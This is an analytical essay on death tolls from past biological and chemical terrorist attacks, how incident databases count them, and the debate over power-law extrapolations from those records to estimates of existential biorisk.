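# Death tolls from past biological and chemical terrorism as a guide to existential biorisk

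## What biological and chemical terrorism has killed so far

Terrorists have used biological and chemical weapons on and off for half a century, and the biological ones have killed very few people. Some researchers still think an engineered pandemic could end civilisation within the next hundred years. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance at 1 in 30 in *The Precipice* (2020). How much can we learn about a very large attack from a few small ones?

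Bioterrorism is the use or threatened use of a pathogen or toxin by a non-state actor for political, religious or ideological ends. Someone who uses the same materials for revenge or money commits a biocrime. Chemical terrorism has the same motives as bioterrorism but uses a toxic chemical, such as chlorine or the nerve agent sarin. Toxins such as ricin share features of both biological and chemical weapons. Most databases class them as biological because living things make them, but, like toxic chemicals, they do not multiply in the victim or spread from person to person.

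Casualty counts combine deaths and injuries, and in this field the two numbers differ unusually widely. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* covers 779 attacks that killed 1,123 people and wounded 9,061. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway accounts for about 60% of the wounded but about 1% of the deaths.

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, which forecasters use as a starting estimate of how often it will happen. To calculate one, they first have to choose a reference class, the set of past events to count. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. No terrorist attack has come close to causing one, so a base rate for it can only come from much smaller events.

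### The main cases

In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated the salad bars of ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella, hoping to keep residents from voting in a local election. The attack injured 751 people, according to *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, a paper on emergency planning that reviews earlier attacks. Nobody died, but the attack still caused by far the most casualties of any bioterrorist attack on record.

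Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement with tens of thousands of members at its height, carried out most of the chemical attacks that people remember. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) recounts that its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum had to set off the coming apocalypse. Scholars dispute whether he wanted human extinction. In June 1994 members released sarin in Matsumoto, killing seven people and injuring about 500. An eighth victim died in 2008, after 14 years in a coma. In December 1994 they used VX, another nerve agent, to murder a man in Osaka who they thought was a police spy. On 20 March 1995 they released sarin in five carriages of the Tokyo subway during the morning rush.

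Published death tolls for the Tokyo attack range from 12 to 14, partly because some victims died later. The Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of attacks since 1970 maintained by START, the University of Maryland's terrorism research centre, lists 12 deaths. Kallenborn and Ackerman give 13. The Japan Times (2020) reported that 13 victims had died by the end of 1996 and that a fourteenth, Sachiko Asakawa, died on 10 March 2020 after being bedridden with severe brain damage since the attack. Injury figures vary much more. The usual figure is 5,500, while ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* reports that more than 6,000 people fell ill. Stricter counts are about 1,000, because most of those who reached a hospital that day had slight symptoms or none.

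Ord gives 22 deaths for all of Aum's chemical attacks together, which matches the sum of 13 in Tokyo, eight in Matsumoto and one from VX. Asakawa died in the month his book came out, and including her brings the total to 23.

The deadliest bioterrorist attack in the standard lists killed five people in the autumn of 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and politicians. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), which used this record to estimate extinction risk, reports "17 infections with 5 fatalities", whereas *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 22 infected and five dead. The second count is right, because 17 people fell ill and survived, in addition to the five who died.

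Insurgents in Iraq and Syria have used chemicals more often than anyone else, and their death toll is the hardest to establish. Between October 2006 and June 2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq and its allies set off 15 bombs containing chlorine. A 2025 review, *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, lists 115 deaths and more than 850 injuries. (It also lists three chlorine bombings by al-Qaeda in 2007, with 23 deaths, which probably belong to the same campaign.) The Soufan Center, a security research organisation, puts the deaths at about 100 and says nobody has directly attributed any of them to chlorine. The explosives did the killing, so a database that codes these events as chemical attacks includes about a hundred deaths that ordinary truck bombs would also have caused.

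The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, later used chlorine and mustard agent, a chemical that blisters skin and lungs. Its worst attack by casualties was in 2016, when 60 rockets carrying mustard injured about 1,500 people near Kirkuk and killed at least one child. For Syria, the Arms Control Association's *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria* cites a local monitoring group that documented five attacks with 132 casualties. Counts of the group's chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria range from 37 to 76, depending on how much the compiler trusts local reports. Most of the attacks happened on or near a battlefield, so it is debatable how many were terrorism.

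| Attack | Weapon | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee poisonings, Oregon, 1984 | Salmonella | 0 | 751 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Matsumoto, 1994 | Sarin | 8 (7 at the time) | about 500 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Osaka, 1994 | VX | 1 | 0 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Tokyo, 1995 | Sarin | 14 (13 by the end of 1996) | 5,500 to 6,000, or about 1,000 on strict counts |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Anthrax | 5 | 17 |
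| Chlorine bombings, Iraq, 2006–2007 | Chlorine with explosives | 100 to 115, none directly attributed to chlorine | more than 850 |
| Islamic State, near Kirkuk, 2016 | Mustard | at least 1 | about 1,500 |

### Aum's biological programme

Aum spent years on biological weapons before it turned to sarin. It had ample money, its own laboratories and scientifically trained members, including Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work and had done graduate research in virology. The group tried to use botulinum toxin against the Japanese parliament and two American naval bases, among other targets. In 1993 it tried to spread anthrax from its Tokyo headquarters, and neighbours complained of a foul smell. None of these attempts is known to have caused any casualties.

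Historians offer several reasons why Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why COVID probably hasn’t helped bioterrorists, despite fears* (2022), blames a mixture of delusion, a very short attention span, incompetence and possibly sabotage from within. The cult's toxin had failed to kill mice in its own tests, but members still tried to use it on people. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a Washington think tank, put more weight on the recruits' lack of laboratory skill, much of which comes only from practice. They also judged that chemical weapons were easier than biological ones for a terrorist group to get. This fits Aum's record, since the cult killed 23 people with nerve agents and nobody with biological weapons, under the same leader and with the same funds.

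The Bulletin article reads Aum's failure in two ways. A pessimist can point out that only a few missteps kept Aum from causing a disaster, and an optimist that a group with nearly every advantage still failed. The mice seem to support both readings. A more careful group would have stopped and fixed the problem, so Aum's failure is weak evidence about what careful people could do. But careful people may not stay in a sect organised around its leader's visions of the apocalypse, and those who do stay may not tell him that the toxin is useless. If so, the groups most drawn to mass killing will tend to be worse at it than their resources suggest.

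The only comparable early case is RISE, a small environmentalist group in 1970s Chicago that wanted to wipe out humanity and repopulate the Earth with enlightened revolutionaries. Its members acquired bacterial cultures, but they had largely taught themselves microbiology, and the police arrested the two leaders before they hurt anyone.

### What the databases count

Several groups have tried to list every incident, not just the famous ones. Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy, did so for a 2015 assessment of gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily). *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) searched the Global Terrorism Database for biological attacks. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used a START database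 that covers only unconventional weapons.

| Dataset | Years | Biological incidents | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Scientific, bioterrorism | 1972–2014 | 42 | 5, all from the anthrax letters | not given |
| Gryphon Scientific, biocrimes | 1990–2015 | 24 | 1 | not given |
| Global Terrorism Database | 1970–2019 | 33 | 9 | 806 |
| START's specialised database | 1990–2020 | 123 | 19 | 59 |

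The injury totals differ because START's specialised database begins in 1990 and so leaves out the Oregon poisonings, which account for 751 of the 806 injuries in the Global Terrorism Database. Without them, the Global Terrorism Database has 55 injuries from bioterrorism in half a century.

The gap between nine deaths and 19 is harder to explain from the published totals. Part of it may be double counting. Tin, Cheng and colleagues count an event that involved both a chemical and a biological agent under each heading, and their deaths by agent add up to 984, four more than their overall total of 980. Four of the 19 biological deaths therefore probably happened in events that also involved a chemical. Broader criteria for what counts as an event probably explain some of the rest.

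Incident counts vary far more than differences in the years covered can explain. The Bulletin article counts about 38 biological attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, while Tin and colleagues (2022) count 33 over the same 50 years. START's earlier catalogue of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents, Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), listed 107 bioterrorist incidents in its 2017 version because it includes failed attempts and early-stage plots. Gryphon's list averages about one bioterrorist incident a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found other estimates ranging from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents of bioterrorism and biocrime a year, and START's specialised database implies four.

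Deaths are the steadier measure. Dividing each total by the years it covers gives between 0.1 and 0.6 bioterrorism deaths a year worldwide. A handful of events caused nearly all the harm. By the Bulletin article's count, only three biological attacks in the Global Terrorism Database caused more than one casualty.

### What distorts the counts

Hoaxes and threats raise the number of recorded incidents. The usual definitions of bioterrorism include threats, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that many recorded events are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. START's specialised database also codes each event by the agent the perpetrator intended to use, even if they never obtained it. Its 123 biological events include 51 with ricin, 13 with botulinum toxin and four with sewage. About half therefore concern toxins, which cannot start an epidemic.

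Counting suspected attacks can also inflate casualty figures. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* describes dozens of poisonings at Afghan schools between 2010 and 2013 that affected more than 2,600 pupils and staff. World Health Organization staff who reviewed such cases up to 2012 found no conclusive evidence of poison. They thought the better explanation was mass psychogenic illness, in which real symptoms spread through a frightened group.

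Unreported cases, on the other hand, make the count too low. Health officials did not recognise the Oregon outbreak as deliberate until about a year later, after the commune had begun to fall apart and its leader had accused his own deputies. Nobody outside Aum noticed its botulinum attacks at the time. START's researchers work from public sources, so they miss more in countries with a weak or censored press. Manheim and Lewis collected 71 accidents and attacks involving dangerous pathogens, of which an earlier search of the medical literature had found three. This shows that few such events reach the journals, but the ratio does not carry over to terrorism, because most of the cases are laboratory accidents, which institutions have reasons to hide.

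Most of the attacks missing from the records are probably failed or small ones. The Global Terrorism Database lists one chemical attack by the East Turkestan Liberation Organization, a Uyghur separatist group, while other records attribute almost two dozen to it in the late 1990s. Both put the death toll at one. Hoaxes and missed failures therefore greatly distort estimates of how often attacks happen or how deadly the average attack is, but they distort estimates of deaths per year much less. The exception would be a deliberate outbreak that doctors mistook for a natural one. Nobody can rule that out, though an outbreak with hundreds of deaths would normally attract investigators.

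All these datasets exclude deaths caused by governments by design. Manheim and Lewis list the Rhodesian state's use of anthrax and other agents in the late 1970s, which infected thousands and killed at least 82, and a 1979 accident at a Soviet anthrax facility in Sverdlovsk that killed more than 100. Each killed more people than all the bioterrorism attacks in the tables above combined. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns before and during the Second World War were on a much larger scale. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a mean of 330 casualties per attack and one regional outbreak with an estimated 30,000 deaths. Excluding states is reasonable when the question is about terrorists, but it removes almost all the deaths when the question is about the danger from biological weapons in general.

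### Adding the chemical attacks

Including chemical attacks changes the death toll more than any other choice of reference class. START's specialised database attributes 123 events, 19 deaths and 59 injuries to biological agents between 1990 and 2020, and 434 events, 965 deaths and 7,540 injuries to chemical agents. Counting both gives about 50 times as many deaths as counting biological attacks alone. Chemical attacks killed an average of 2.22 people each, compared with 0.15 for biological attacks.

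The Tokyo attack alone caused roughly 70% of the chemical injuries, but the best-known attacks account for a small share of the deaths. Aum's attacks, which killed 23 people, and the Iraqi chlorine bombings together account for fewer than 140 of the 965 deaths, even counting everyone killed by the blasts. The rest must come from attacks that are rarely discussed in this context, such as those in Cambodia, which has the highest average in the data at 12 deaths per attack.

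The most recent study of the chemical record, *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025), identifies 353 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database and reports 44 deaths and 996 injuries. These totals cannot be right, because the paper's own table includes one attack with 200 deaths and another with 5,500 injuries. The paper also lists seven deaths and 500 injuries for Tokyo, but those are the figures for Matsumoto. Its yearly counts of attacks are more useful. They peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year by 2020 and 2021. No dataset discussed here goes beyond 2021.

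Chemical attacks are arguably worth counting, because they come from the same sorts of groups, sometimes the very same group, and add data where data are scarce. They are evidence of how many people want to kill with unconventional weapons and how competent those people are, but much poorer evidence of how large an attack could get. A chemical harms only the people it reaches, whereas a contagious pathogen, as Kallenborn and Ackerman point out, copies itself and spreads on its own, with no obvious upper limit. The biological record is hardly better evidence on this point, since anthrax, ricin and botulinum toxin do not pass from person to person, and no terrorist group has yet started an epidemic that kept spreading after the attack.

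## Extrapolating from past attacks to the risk of extinction

Extrapolating from the five deaths caused by the anthrax letters to a probability of extinction requires an estimate of how often attacks a billion times deadlier will happen. Millett and Snyder-Beattie made this estimate with a power law, in which each tenfold rise in an event's size cuts its frequency by the same factor.

### How a power law works

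Suppose that 1,000 attacks each kill at least one person, and that attacks become ten times rarer with every tenfold rise in deaths. Then 100 of the attacks kill at least ten people, ten kill at least 100 and one kills at least 1,000. The tail exponent measures how fast the number of attacks falls as the death toll rises, and here it is 1. With an exponent of 0.5, each tenfold rise in deaths divides the number of attacks by only 10^0.5, or about 3.2. Then about 316 attacks kill at least ten people, 100 kill at least 100 and about 32 kill at least 1,000.

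In symbols, if every event in the group kills at least *m* people, the chance that a given event kills at least *x* is (*x*/*m*)^-*k*, where *k* is the tail exponent. Each thousandfold increase in deaths therefore cuts the frequency by the same factor, whether from ten to 10,000 or from 10,000 to 10 million. This lets researchers use small events to estimate the frequency of much larger ones, provided the pattern continues beyond the data.

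### The 2017 calculation

For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a tail exponent of 0.5. Their calculation has four lines:

1. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^-0.5, which is 0.000014, or about 1 in 70,000.
2. Terrorists carry out one biological attack a year.
3. An attack that kills more than 5 billion people has a 10% chance of ending in extinction, for example because society breaks down.
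4. Multiplying these gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million a year.

For war, they used an exponent of 0.41 from 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, which implies that about 1 war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. A new war started roughly every two years in that period. They then added a step, assuming that biological weapons would cause 10% of wars this deadly, and again assumed that 10% of these cases would end in extinction. The resulting extinction risk is 5 in 10 million a year.

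The same article contains two other estimates. One comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one. The other starts from Gryphon Scientific's assessment of research on potential pandemic pathogens, which estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that a laboratory accident in the United States would cause a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include research in other countries. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary". This gives an annual risk of existential catastrophe between 1.6 × 10^-8 and 8 × 10^-7, half from accidents and half from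 deliberate misuse.

| Model | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemic | not given | 2% by 2100 (1 in 50) |
| Pathogen research | 1.6 × 10^-8 to 8 × 10^-7 | 0.00016% to 0.008% (1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500) |
| Power law, terrorism | 1.4 × 10^-6 | 0.014% (1 in 7,000) |
| Power law, war | 5 × 10^-7 | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) |

The survey figure is about 140 times as high as the power-law figure for terrorism, and Ord's 1 in 30 is about 240 times as high. Only the two models with lower estimates use any data on accidents or attacks.

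Millett and Snyder-Beattie described all three models as initial guesses, accurate to an order of magnitude at best, and said the true risk could still be many orders of magnitude away. They also thought the data-based models left out the main source of future danger, which is technology that lets many more people build advanced biological weapons. They wanted to compare ways of spending money on biosecurity. Counting the lives of future generations, they found that reducing extinction risk was at least 100 times more cost-effective than preventing small attacks, even on their lowest estimate, so the conclusion would hold despite quite large errors in the inputs.

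### Checking the inputs

The first problem is that the rate of attacks includes those that killed nobody. The rate of one a year comes from Gryphon's list of 42 bioterrorism incidents, of which only the anthrax letters were fatal, but a power law that starts at one death describes only fatal attacks. If all 42 had followed a power law with exponent 0.5, about 13 would have killed at least ten people, four at least 100 and one at least 1,000. Using the rate of fatal attacks, one in 43 years, cuts the extinction risk about fortyfold, to roughly 3 in 100 million a year. One event is too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

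Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, independently estimated how likely an attack as deadly as 9/11 had been, given all the other attacks between 1968 and 2007. For chemical and biological weapons, they put the chance of at least one such attack at 2.3% over the 40 years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's formula gives 54% with one attack a year, and just under 2% with the fatal rate. The second figure is close to Clauset and Woodard's partly by luck, because they included chemical attacks and Gryphon's list does not. Their estimate is also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 8.5%, because they had few attacks to work with.

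The exponent is harder to check. Millett and Snyder-Beattie attribute the figure of 0.5 to past studies, but they do not state in their main text how many attacks it is based on or whether it describes deaths or injuries. It may come from *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, a 2007 article by Clauset, Young and Gleditsch in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, which they cite for power laws in terrorism. According to Clauset and Woodard, that article found heavier tails for unconventional weapons than for guns, knives or explosives, meaning that a larger share of the unconventional attacks were very large. This supports a low exponent for chemical and biological attacks, though not 0.5 in particular.

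To illustrate the formula, Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that attacks with more than 1,000 casualties, such as Aum Shinrikyo's, should be about 30 times rarer than attacks that kill one person. Nearly all of Aum's casualties were injuries, but the formula uses the same exponent to estimate the chance of an attack that kills 5 billion people. If the exponent of 0.5 describes injuries, it probably overstates how common very deadly attacks are.

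The war version may contain an error in the opposite direction. Lists of wars usually leave out small ones. The Correlates of War dataset, a standard source, includes only wars with at least 1,000 deaths. If the 97 wars met a similar threshold, the power law should start at 1,000 deaths instead of one. That would multiply the result by about 17, to 9 in a million a year.

Both versions also rely on the guess that 10% of attacks or wars with 5 billion deaths would end in extinction. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo objects that people tend to choose numbers between 1% and 99% for events they do not understand, when the right answer could be far smaller. His criticism of this habit is fair, but correcting the 10% can raise the estimate at most tenfold, and the figure would have to be thousands of times too high to matter as much as the exponent.

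### How much the exponent matters

Clauset and Woodard studied 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks of all kinds. The 994 that killed at least ten people fit a power law with a density exponent of 2.4, which describes how common attacks of about a given size are. The tail exponent, which describes how common attacks of at least a given size are, is always one lower, so here it is 1.4. Each tenfold rise in the minimum death toll makes attacks about 25 times rarer, compared with about three times under a tail exponent of 0.5.

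If the tail exponent is 1.4, an attack that kills at least ten people has a (500 million)^-1.4 chance of killing 5 billion, or about 7 in 10 trillion. There were about 25 such attacks a year. Keeping Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that an attack killing 5 billion people has a 10% chance of causing extinction, the annual risk is below 2 in a trillion, nearly a million times lower than their figure for biological attacks alone. Under their cost formula, saving one year of life would cost about $15 million, up from about $18. Their argument for giving priority to extinction risk would fail if it rested on this model alone.

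Other groups of events give other exponents:

| Events | Tail exponent | Smallest toll in the formula | Chance that one event kills 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars, 1820–1997 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Biological and chemical terrorism | 0.5 | 1 | 1 in 70,000 |
| International terrorism before 1998 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 in a billion |
| All terrorism, 1968–2007 | 1.4 | 10 | 1 in 1.5 trillion |
| All terrorism, Global Terrorism Database, 1970–2007 | 1.91 | 39 | 1 in 3,000 trillion |

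The last three exponents are all from Clauset and Woodard. Two of them describe deadly terrorism worldwide over roughly the same decades, and they differ mainly because two teams compiled the lists of attacks by different rules. That difference changes the estimated chance of 5 billion deaths by a factor of about 2,000.

Whether the exponent is above or below 1 also determines which attacks account for most of the expected deaths. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the deaths it would cause, summed over possible events. When the exponent is below 1, attacks become rarer more slowly than they become deadlier, so the largest possible attacks account for most of the total, whereas with an exponent of 1.4 small attacks do. With an exponent of 0.5, one fatal attack a year and a ceiling of 5 billion deaths, expected deaths are about 140,000 a year. Even with one fatal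 attack every 43 years they exceed 3,000 a year, while the recorded average is less than one. A few decades of data would almost always lack the rare attacks that dominate the sum, so this gap does not refute the exponent. But anyone who accepts 0.5 has to believe that nearly all the danger comes from attacks deadlier than any on record.

Applying the exponent of 1.4 to biological weapons would also be a mistake, because the data behind it come mostly from attacks with bombs and guns. Death tolls from chemical and biological attacks seem to have a heavier tail, so their exponent is probably lower, but there are too few fatal attacks to say by how much.

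A power law may not be the right curve. Clauset and Woodard compared it with two others, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, which both eventually fall faster than any power law. There was not enough data to tell which of the three fits best. To estimate the probability of 9/11, they removed it from the data, drew thousands of random resamples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each and averaged the results. The log-normal gave an 11% chance of at least one attack that deadly in 40 years, the stretched exponential 19% and the power law 30% to 35%. These estimates are close enough to be useful, but the 9/11 attack in New York, which they recorded as 2,749 deaths, was only about six times deadlier than the next largest attack in the data. An attack that killed 5 billion people would be almost 2 million times deadlier than 9/11. At that scale the three curves give very different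 probabilities, and we can't tell from past attacks which curve to use.

Clauset and Woodard's forecasts concerned attacks the size of 9/11 and reached only ten years ahead, a much shorter extrapolation than one to human extinction. They still warned that their method assumes a stable process, and that changes in technology, population and politics make stability unlikely over the long term.

### Fitting many distributions at once

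Because the right curve is unknown, Grilo (2023), in *Can a terrorist attack cause human extinction?*, tried all 111 types of distribution in a standard software library. For terrorism, he estimated an annual extinction risk of about 4 in a quadrillion. He then applied the method to wars, using combatant deaths in each year from 1816 to 2014 as a share of the world's population. He fitted every distribution to the worst tenth of those years. Assuming that combatants made up half of all war deaths, he found a median annual extinction risk of 6.36 × 10^-14 across the 100 best fits, or about once in 16 trillion years.

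Of the 111 distributions, 102 fitted the data almost equally well by Grilo's measure, but their estimates ranged from zero to 15.7% a year. A power law gave 0.0122% a year, nearly the same rate as in an earlier estimate by the researcher Stephen Clare, who put the chance of an extinction-level war by the end of the century at about 1%. The distribution that statistical theory recommends for extreme events gave exactly zero, because its best-fitting version has a maximum death toll smaller than the whole population.

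Clare accepted that his own estimate had been too high, but thought a figure as small as Grilo's meant the method was flawed. If the starting point is once in 15 trillion years, almost no evidence about nuclear arsenals or new weapons could raise the risk to a level worth worrying about. He also doubted that wars since 1816 all come from one unchanging distribution, because new technology and a more connected world helped make the Second World War so large.

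He and other readers also objected to the median. If you do not know which distribution is right, the overall probability of extinction is the average of their estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right, and a few high estimates can dominate it. For the same 100 distributions, the simple mean is 0.132% a year, about 20 billion times the median. Grilo replied that a mean lets a few badly calibrated models outweigh all the rest, and some of the high estimates are indeed absurd. In a later study of conflicts since 1400, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, he pointed out that a risk of 5% a year, which some distributions implied, would have left humanity almost no chance of surviving to 2000.

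This rules out the most extreme models but not the power law, whose annual risk of 0.0122% would have given humanity a 93% chance of surviving those six centuries. Someone who gives the power law a 1% chance of being right, and assumes no risk under any other distribution, would put the annual risk at about 1 in a million. That is about 20 million times Grilo's median. Millett and Snyder-Beattie made the more general point that doubt about an extremely low estimate usually raises the estimated risk.

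Grilo's better argument against the power law itself is that deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, so the curve must eventually bend downwards. He thinks the data already show the bend. Under his power law, a war that killed a tenth of humanity in one year would have about a 15% chance of killing everyone, which Grilo found far too high and Clare found high but not ludicrous. In the study of conflicts since 1400, the estimated risk fell as Grilo restricted the fit to deadlier years, reaching about 9 in a trillion a year when he used only the worst 32. Aaron Clauset, who commented on the war study, said of the whole exercise that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". He also warned against reading too much into an apparent bend in the data. Chance distorts the largest events most because they are the rarest, so data that truly follow a power law will often appear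 to bend.

One reader proposed testing the method by applying it to deaths from asteroids over the past 200 years. It would give practically no chance of an impact that kills a billion people, although astronomers have other evidence that large asteroids exist and sometimes hit the Earth. Grilo answered that extrapolation becomes less reliable the further it goes beyond the data. Deaths in the worst year of war in his data would have to be multiplied by at most about 300 to reach extinction, whereas deaths from asteroids would have to be multiplied by at least 10 million. Bioterrorism is an even worse candidate for extrapolation by that standard, since five deaths would have to be multiplied by more than a billion.

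The choice of reference class matters as much as how far one extrapolates. Grilo's *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* extrapolated from past pandemics instead and reached a different answer, "possibly". A commenter who processed the same data differently found that a power law with a cut-off fitted well and gave much lower probabilities for the worst cases. A biological attack that could end humanity would almost certainly have to cause a pandemic, but no attack in the terrorism record has done so, and data on past pandemics can't be used to estimate how often someone will start one on purpose.

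## Thorstad's case against high estimates, and the replies

Past attacks can be used to support almost any estimate of existential biorisk, so much of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, places it on those who give high estimates. Many leading effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good) put the chance of an existential biological catastrophe by 2100 at between 1.0% and 3.3%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is at the top of that range, while his estimate for natural pandemics is 1 in 10,000.

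Thorstad built his case over five blog posts, Parts 9 to 13 of a longer series. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Most events have a minuscule chance of ending civilisation, so anyone who claims a chance above 1% needs detailed and strong arguments.
2. About a dozen considerations suggest that the risk is low. Biologists have confirmed only one mammal extinction from disease, that of a rat on Christmas Island. Europe recovered from plagues that killed between a quarter and half of the people in affected areas. Simple public health measures may have cut Covid-19 cases in Wuhan and Hubei 67-fold by the end of February 2020. Many specialists doubt that terrorists could build a radically new pathogen, or that they want to.
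3. The published arguments for high estimates do not outweigh these considerations. Many of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates are far below 1% and have little support, and Ord mostly lists facts that sceptics already accept.
4. So nobody has yet given a good enough reason to believe the high estimates.

The rat and the plagues are stronger evidence against Ord's figure for natural pandemics than against his figure for engineered ones, because nobody designed those diseases to kill. Thorstad's appeal to specialists is also weak because, as one reader pointed out, it rested on two papers with seven authors in total and a panel of four, which is too few people to show what most experts think.

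Another reader complained that Thorstad called Ord's estimate extremely high without offering one of his own. Thorstad later said in *David Thorstad*, a 2025 episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, that he would, if pressed, put existential risk from all causes a couple of orders of magnitude below estimates such as Ord's 1 in 6. He gave no separate figure for biology, but cutting Ord's 1 in 30 a hundredfold would give about 1 in 3,000.

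### How much of the case rests on past attacks

Deaths from terrorism play a small part in this argument. The only such death toll in Thorstad's Part 13 is the 22 people killed by Aum, which appears in a passage quoted from Ord, and Thorstad draws no conclusion from it. Past death tolls matter mainly because Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power-law models use them. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is about 240 times their estimate of extinction risk from terrorism and about 670 times their estimate for war.

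Ord's estimate covers both terrorists and states, so a fairer comparison adds the terrorism and war figures, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 175. If the war model should have started at 1,000 deaths instead of one, the gap falls to a factor of about 34. Thorstad does not endorse any of these figures, but uses them to argue that even the most favourable published power law gives a risk far below Ord's estimate.

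Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models leave out future technology and cover only extinction, whereas Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 includes permanent collapse. A survey in the same article as the models gave 2%, well inside the range that Thorstad disputes. The comparison shows that Ord's figure cannot come from the record of past attacks, but he never said that he derived it from that record.

### Ord's reading of the record

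Ord accepts that biological weapons have killed few people, but replies that there may be too little data to generalise from. He adds that deaths seem to follow a power law, in which case a run of small attacks does not rule out a huge one. His main worry is wider access to biotechnology. As more people learn to use a technique, the chance grows that one of them wants to do harm, and he has said in an interview that the pool of people able to do so could become "thousands or millions of times larger".

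Thorstad calls the first two points fair enough but says they do not lead to anything like 1 in 30. He is right, since scarce data makes very low estimates easier to defend as well as high ones. On access, he objects that Ord asks what will happen when a group like Aum can create a pandemic, but never shows that such a group will soon be able to. Gryphon Scientific's thousand-page assessment of gain-of-function research did not mention existential risk, and the worst case it modelled had 80 million casualties, about 1% of the world's population.

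Steven Byrnes replied in a comment on the post that Ord's estimate covers the period to 2100. Amateur biology in 2085 could be far more dangerous than it is today, and nobody can have empirical evidence about 2085 yet. Vasco Grilo, who had estimated tiny risks by extrapolating from terrorism and war, answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too. He also suggested that trends could supply some evidence, for example if laboratory accidents rise as DNA sequencing gets cheaper. Byrnes's point seems decisive against using studies of today's hobbyists to rule out danger later in the century, but it doesn't show that the danger is as high as 1 in 30.

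Secrecy makes the burden of proof harder to apply here than in most fields. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that when he asked effective altruists for a detailed argument, they called it an information hazard, meaning that publishing it could help an attacker. He said he asked one of them why they hadn't taken the argument to the CIA, and got no answer. If the people with the best arguments have a reason to withhold them, the lack of a published argument is weaker evidence than usual that no good one exists. But outsiders still can't base a higher estimate on an argument they have never seen.

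In the same interview, Thorstad said that his disagreement with effective altruists is entirely about priors, the probabilities people assign before looking at the evidence. He said both sides usually agree within an hour that there is little evidence, and then each keeps roughly its original estimate.

### What Aum wanted

Ord's chief example of people who want to destroy the world is Aum Shinrikyo, which he says "sought to bring about the destruction of humanity". Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote that the cult wanted biological weapons "for the express purpose of causing extinction". Thorstad's *Epistemics* (2023) rejects both statements, relying on a book about Aum by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. According to Lifton, the cult's leader, Asahara, expected to survive Armageddon with a small band of followers, who would then shape the world's religious future. The cult planned communes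 called Lotus Villages, and one of its leading doctors said in a radio broadcast with Asahara that Aum could rebuild medicine from nothing after a third world war.

Kallenborn and Ackerman broadly support this account. They class Aum with groups that want to destroy a corrupt world to make way for a better one. Many members of such groups expect a chosen few to survive, while others accept that everyone will die and trust that something immortal will remain. The evidence therefore favours Thorstad on extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman still say Aum had existential aims, because they count the global collapse of civilisation as existential, as well as extinction.

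Thorstad gives two reasons why the difference matters. Survivors could rebuild, so killing nearly everyone is much less bad for the long-term future than killing everyone. Killing everyone except your own group is also harder, because any bunker, remote island or vaccine that protects you would probably be available to others. The second reason assumes that attackers plan sensibly, but Aum was so careless with its own toxin tests that it could easily have misjudged its chances of survival.

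Aum is still a poor example of a capable group that wants everyone dead, and better examples are hard to find. RISE also planned for a few people to survive. Kallenborn and Ackerman found a clearer wish for extinction among extreme environmentalists, including a 1989 item in the *Earth First! Journal* calling for research on a virus that would kill only humans. They think at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. Forming a group is harder because most members would have to share that wish, and few ideologies lead to it. That difficulty protects everyone else for as long as an attack on that scale requires a group.

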